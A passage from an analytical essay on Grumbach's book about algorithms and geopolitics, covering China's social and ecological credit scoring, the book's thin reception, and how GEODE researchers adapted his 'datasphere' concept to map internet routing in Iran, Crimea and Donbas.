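China's social credit system, launched in 2014, is the obvious place to look for a society that monitors itself to enforce good behaviour. It is a loose collection of blacklists, ratings and rewards. René stresses that it is only partly digital. Much of it still depends on human investigations and local decisions. It mainly targets companies, while ratings of individuals remain marginal and often voluntary. Some of it is still harsh, since people on a blacklist can be banned from travelling without any independent procedure, and their relatives may suffer as well.

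René studied ecological credit by reading about ten texts by Party intellectuals, along with official rules and published ratings. She did no interviews, so she can describe the system's design better than its daily use. In Zhejiang, the province with the most advanced version, companies receive a score out of 1,000 that places them in one of five levels. The highest-rated companies get priority for loans and licences, and the lowest-rated may lose access to public contracts. Companies supply most of the data, subject to audits and random checks, and those with high scores face fewer checks.

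The environmental part of the score measures whether a company obeys state standards, not the condition of the environment around its factories. More than 90% of the industrial sites inspected in early 2021 complied with most of the indicators, and results were similar in 2025. René suggests that officials may tolerate false figures or that the standards may be too weak. She concludes that nobody can establish an environmental benefit, and that the system is rather lenient towards the industries that contribute most to China's economic power. The journal *Géopolitique, Réseau, Énergie, Environnement, Nature* describes China's air and soil quality as still concerning, despite the "war against pollution" the country declared in 2014.

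This is an example of the false sense of control that Grumbach and van der Leeuw attribute to Western science. It also reflects an older information asymmetry. When Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, local officials routinely falsified environmental data, and the central government could not judge their performance. A system that relies on self-reporting and local inspectors has not solved that problem.

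Lishui, a city in Zhejiang, has the scheme closest to the citizen monitoring Grumbach describes. Half of a resident's score comes from provincial social credit and half from an ecological score, based on a list of good and bad behaviour covering transport, waste, energy use and "green funerals". Grades run from AAA to C. Residents with good grades can get free rides, library loans without a deposit or holiday vouchers, and there is no penalty for a bad grade. The authorities present the scheme as voluntary, although René also writes that every permanent resident receives a grade.

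Private companies have come closer to carbon accounting. In 2016 Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial launched Ant Forest, an app that awards points for low-carbon choices such as taking the bus. Users spend the points on virtual trees, which the programme matches with real ones in areas at risk of desertification. In 2022 Alibaba added the "88 Carbon Account", which rewards careful consumption with points that users can exchange for shopping vouchers. These vouchers help people consume more, whereas a carbon ration would cap their consumption.

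### Are Chinese norms spreading?

There is more evidence of China's ambitions than of other countries adopting its model. NBR (2022), a report from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research organisation, describes China as working from the bottom up, by building digital infrastructure and platforms in other countries, and from the top down, by influencing technical standards and systems of governance. Institut Jacques Delors (2025), a European think tank's report on relations with China, devotes a chapter to strengthening Europe's power to set norms in response to Chinese ambitions in technical standards. European concern is therefore real, but a country can adopt a Chinese standard for network equipment without scoring its citizens.

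René thinks the ecological credit ratings of companies could serve as an exportable "format", because their emphasis on transparency makes them look compatible with liberal market economies. She names no country that has adopted them. More than a hundred brands, including Starbucks and Estée Lauder, have joined Ant Forest, though perhaps only to reach Chinese customers.

The scoring method for the Chinese ratings is public and companies can see their results, whereas European banks generally keep their credit-scoring models closed and don't give customers free access to their scores. The designers of the Chinese system openly took inspiration from financial scoring in Europe and the United States.

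## How were the book and its ideas received?

There seem to be no readily available reviews of *L'empire des algorithmes* in French journals of geopolitics, social science or computing, and no interviews with Grumbach about the book or later works that cite it. It is therefore unclear what critics praised or disputed, and whether Grumbach has defended or revised any of its claims since 2022. The book may still have received attention, since many French journals keep their reviews behind a paywall and a radio interview may leave no written trace.

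The reception of his earlier ideas is better documented, especially the datasphere, which his colleagues at GEODE took up two years before the book came out.

### Traces of the book

On its page for the book, Dunod lists one item under the heading "La presse en parle" ("In the press"). The item is from Fabula, a French website for literary research, and its title translates roughly as "The fragmentation of forms, theories and teaching practices in literature under the impact of digital technology". The title mentions neither Grumbach nor geopolitics, and it reads more like a call for papers than a book review, though the text might cite the book in passing. Publishers usually display good reviews when they have them, so Dunod may have had few, or it may not have updated the page for years.

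The French defence ministry's digital library catalogues Grumbach's book, which shows that librarians thought it relevant, but not whether anyone in the ministry used it.

Grumbach also prepared a seminar on very similar themes for the Politecnico di Milano. The abstract, *The emergence of control society at the time of planetary boundaries*, describes new balances of power between platforms and states, and between nations, depending on how much digital power they control. It also describes how societies have to adapt to unwanted changes in their environment. This is close to the publisher's summary of the book, but the seminar's date is unclear, so it could be an early version of the argument or a later presentation of it.

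According to the abstract, platforms have "a decisive normative role" and "an unparalleled coercive force". The second phrase is hard to accept literally, since only states can use physical force, but Grumbach may have meant that platforms can penalize enormous numbers of people at once.

### A citation of the 2018 article

Researchers still cite Grumbach's earlier papers. In *The Transhumanist Anthropocene*, Schütze and Latzer (2025) cite the 2018 article in which he and Hamant suggested that scarcity might have encouraged digital exchange. It is one of seven works cited in support of their opening sentence, which calls digitalisation a defining feature of the Anthropocene but does not mention the scarcity hypothesis. The citation shows that the article has a place in the literature on digital technology and the environment, but it is not evidence of how the book was received.

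The paper is about transhumanism, the belief that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Schütze and Latzer argue that humanity has transformed the planet and is now directing the same force at human nature. They worry that transhumanist ideas make the climate crisis look less urgent and encourage governments to rely on technical solutions. Their criticism is aimed at transhumanists, though a similar worry could apply to the closely monitored society that Grumbach and van der Leeuw imagined.

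Some of Schütze and Latzer's other ideas resemble Grumbach's. The two describe digitalisation as three processes that reinforce each other: turning life into data, letting algorithms make decisions, and organising markets through platforms. This is much like the loops in the 2021 paper, but they take it from Latzer's 2022 work.

They also review objections to the word "Anthropocene". Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, for example, argued in 2014 that the term implies that humanity as a whole is responsible for damage caused by a small minority, the owners of the means of production. A reader could make the same objection to Grumbach's subtitle, but Malm and Hornborg were writing eight years before the book was published.

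### From data to territory

In 2020 *Hérodote* devoted a double issue to the geopolitics of the datasphere. In the editorial, Douzet credits Grumbach with first theorising the "sphère des données" (sphere of data). Douzet is the director of Grumbach's research centre, not an outsider, and the editorial can't be a response to the book, which appeared two years later.

Douzet adopted the idea because she found an older one, cyberspace, too narrow. From the late 2000s, governments described cyberspace in their security doctrines as a source of threats and a territory to master. France's 2013 white paper on defence recognised it as a military domain, alongside land, sea, air and space, and *Hérodote* published its first issue on the subject the following year. By 2020, Douzet thought the term no longer conveyed the scale of what states were facing. Cars, household appliances and even pacemakers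 contained sensors, and traces of people's behaviour had become useful to companies, armies and criminals.

During the American presidential election of 2016, hackers stole emails from the Democratic Party and WikiLeaks published them. The government then feared an attack on voter rolls and voting machines, but the interference worked through public opinion, by exploiting the country's political divisions. Douzet writes that Camille François and Herbert Lin, in their article for the issue, attribute this oversight to a Western, technology-centred view of cyberspace, in which manipulating information does not count as cyberwarfare.

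Bergé and Grumbach's definition of the datasphere had left control aside. Douzet changed the definition in two ways. She first widened it to include the technologies that support the data and their interactions with the physical, human and political world. She then treated this wider datasphere as a spatial ensemble, a term used by the geographer Yves Lacoste, the founder of *Hérodote*, for a phenomenon that one can observe and map through its characteristics. Examples include a river basin and the area where people speak a certain language. Such areas rarely have the same borders, and where they overlap there may be friction and sometimes conflict.

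This let her ask who claims which part of the datasphere. The datasphere isn't a territory in the usual geographical sense, but people have long pictured the internet as one. Its pioneers imagined an independent land of sharing and freedom, while states came to see it as a dangerous place to be secured, and even a battlefield. A government that regards part of the datasphere as its own may try to give it a border. For Douzet, this is one way to understand "digital sovereignty", and Russia is her clearest example. Its laws since 2012 require companies to store data about Russian citizens in Russia and manufacturers to install Russian software on consumer devices. They also provide for controlling the routes data takes and cutting the Russian network off from the global internet.

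Her version brings back the question of control, but it covers all data, the machines behind it and its effects on society, which leaves very little out. The issue includes articles on 5G, cryptocurrency mining in Siberia and Russian Twitter accounts in the Benalla affair, a French political scandal. These seem to have little in common beyond being digital, and their authors could probably have written most of them without the word "datasphere". The last part of the issue is still about the strategies of powerful states "in cyberspace". Hérodote's announcement, *Géopolitique de la Datasphère*, describes the datasphere as a notion that had only just emerged, and does not name Grumbach.

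### Iran, Crimea and Donbas

GEODE's work on internet routes is a more demanding use of the idea. An ordinary map can show cables and data centres, but it doesn't reliably show how data travels, because two networks in the same city may have no direct connection and exchange traffic through another country. The researchers therefore also use graphs, in which points represent actors or networks and lines represent the links between them. Where they know a point's physical location, they can compare the graph with the map.

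For internet routes, the links come largely from the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces its addresses to its neighbours, which pass the announcement on, and each network selects from the paths it receives. Researchers who collect these announcements can reconstruct many of the connections between networks and look for places where many paths meet. Whoever controls such a place can block or redirect traffic.

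Douzet reports that this research uncovered Iran's strategy for disconnecting the country from the global datasphere. She cites *The geopolitics behind the routes of data travel*, a 2019 paper she wrote with three colleagues. When Iran cut off its internet that November, *Le Monde* interviewed her under a headline that called such a sophisticated blockage a first. A crude shutdown also stops domestic banks and public services. But if nearly all foreign traffic passes through a few networks that the state controls, the state can close those networks and keep much of the domestic internet running.

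The researchers studied a network that was fragmenting in Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014, and in Donbas, where fighting began the same year. Douzet describes this fragmentation as "topological", meaning that it occurs in the pattern of connections, and attributes it to power rivalries and Russia's strategies for taking territory in Ukraine. For example, a local network might lose its links to Ukrainian operators and start to reach the rest of the world through Russian ones. Russia would then be better placed to watch or interrupt the network's traffic, even though no equipment had moved.

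The editorial covers both cases in a single sentence, so it is more useful as an explanation of the method than as evidence for the findings. Routing data can also show only that connections changed, and when. Researchers need to know the region's politics to explain why, since an operator might switch supplier because of an order from the authorities, a damaged cable or a lower price.

These studies also don't use the term "datasphere" quite as Grumbach first meant it. Research on routes is about networks, which he and his co-authors had mostly counted as part of cyberspace.

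The main actors also differ. Grumbach's papers concentrate on platforms that hold more information than governments do, whereas in Iran and Ukraine states use their power over infrastructure to control what passes through it. These cases show that control over information can strengthen a state, though they don't refute his argument. Douzet takes a middle position, describing platforms as both a challenge to state sovereignty and essential partners in exercising it.

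### What happened to the environment?

Douzet notes that Grumbach theorised the sphere of data within the framework of the Anthropocene, but her own definition doesn't depend on that framework. His article on climate and digital government opens the issue of Hérodote, which presents the link between the two as a way into the subject. The issue then turns to the manipulation of information, strategic technologies and the rivalry between powers, and none of the other articles Douzet introduces is about climate change.

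His colleagues thus adopted the concept of the datasphere without the environmental argument, although the publisher's summary of the book calls it illusory to separate the two. GEODE's military ties may be one reason. France's armed forces ministry had preselected it for a "centre of excellence" label, and its partners included the military academy of Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. Its researchers had good reason to study cyberattacks and internet routes, which they could do without deciding whether environmental limits had anything to do with the rise of platforms.
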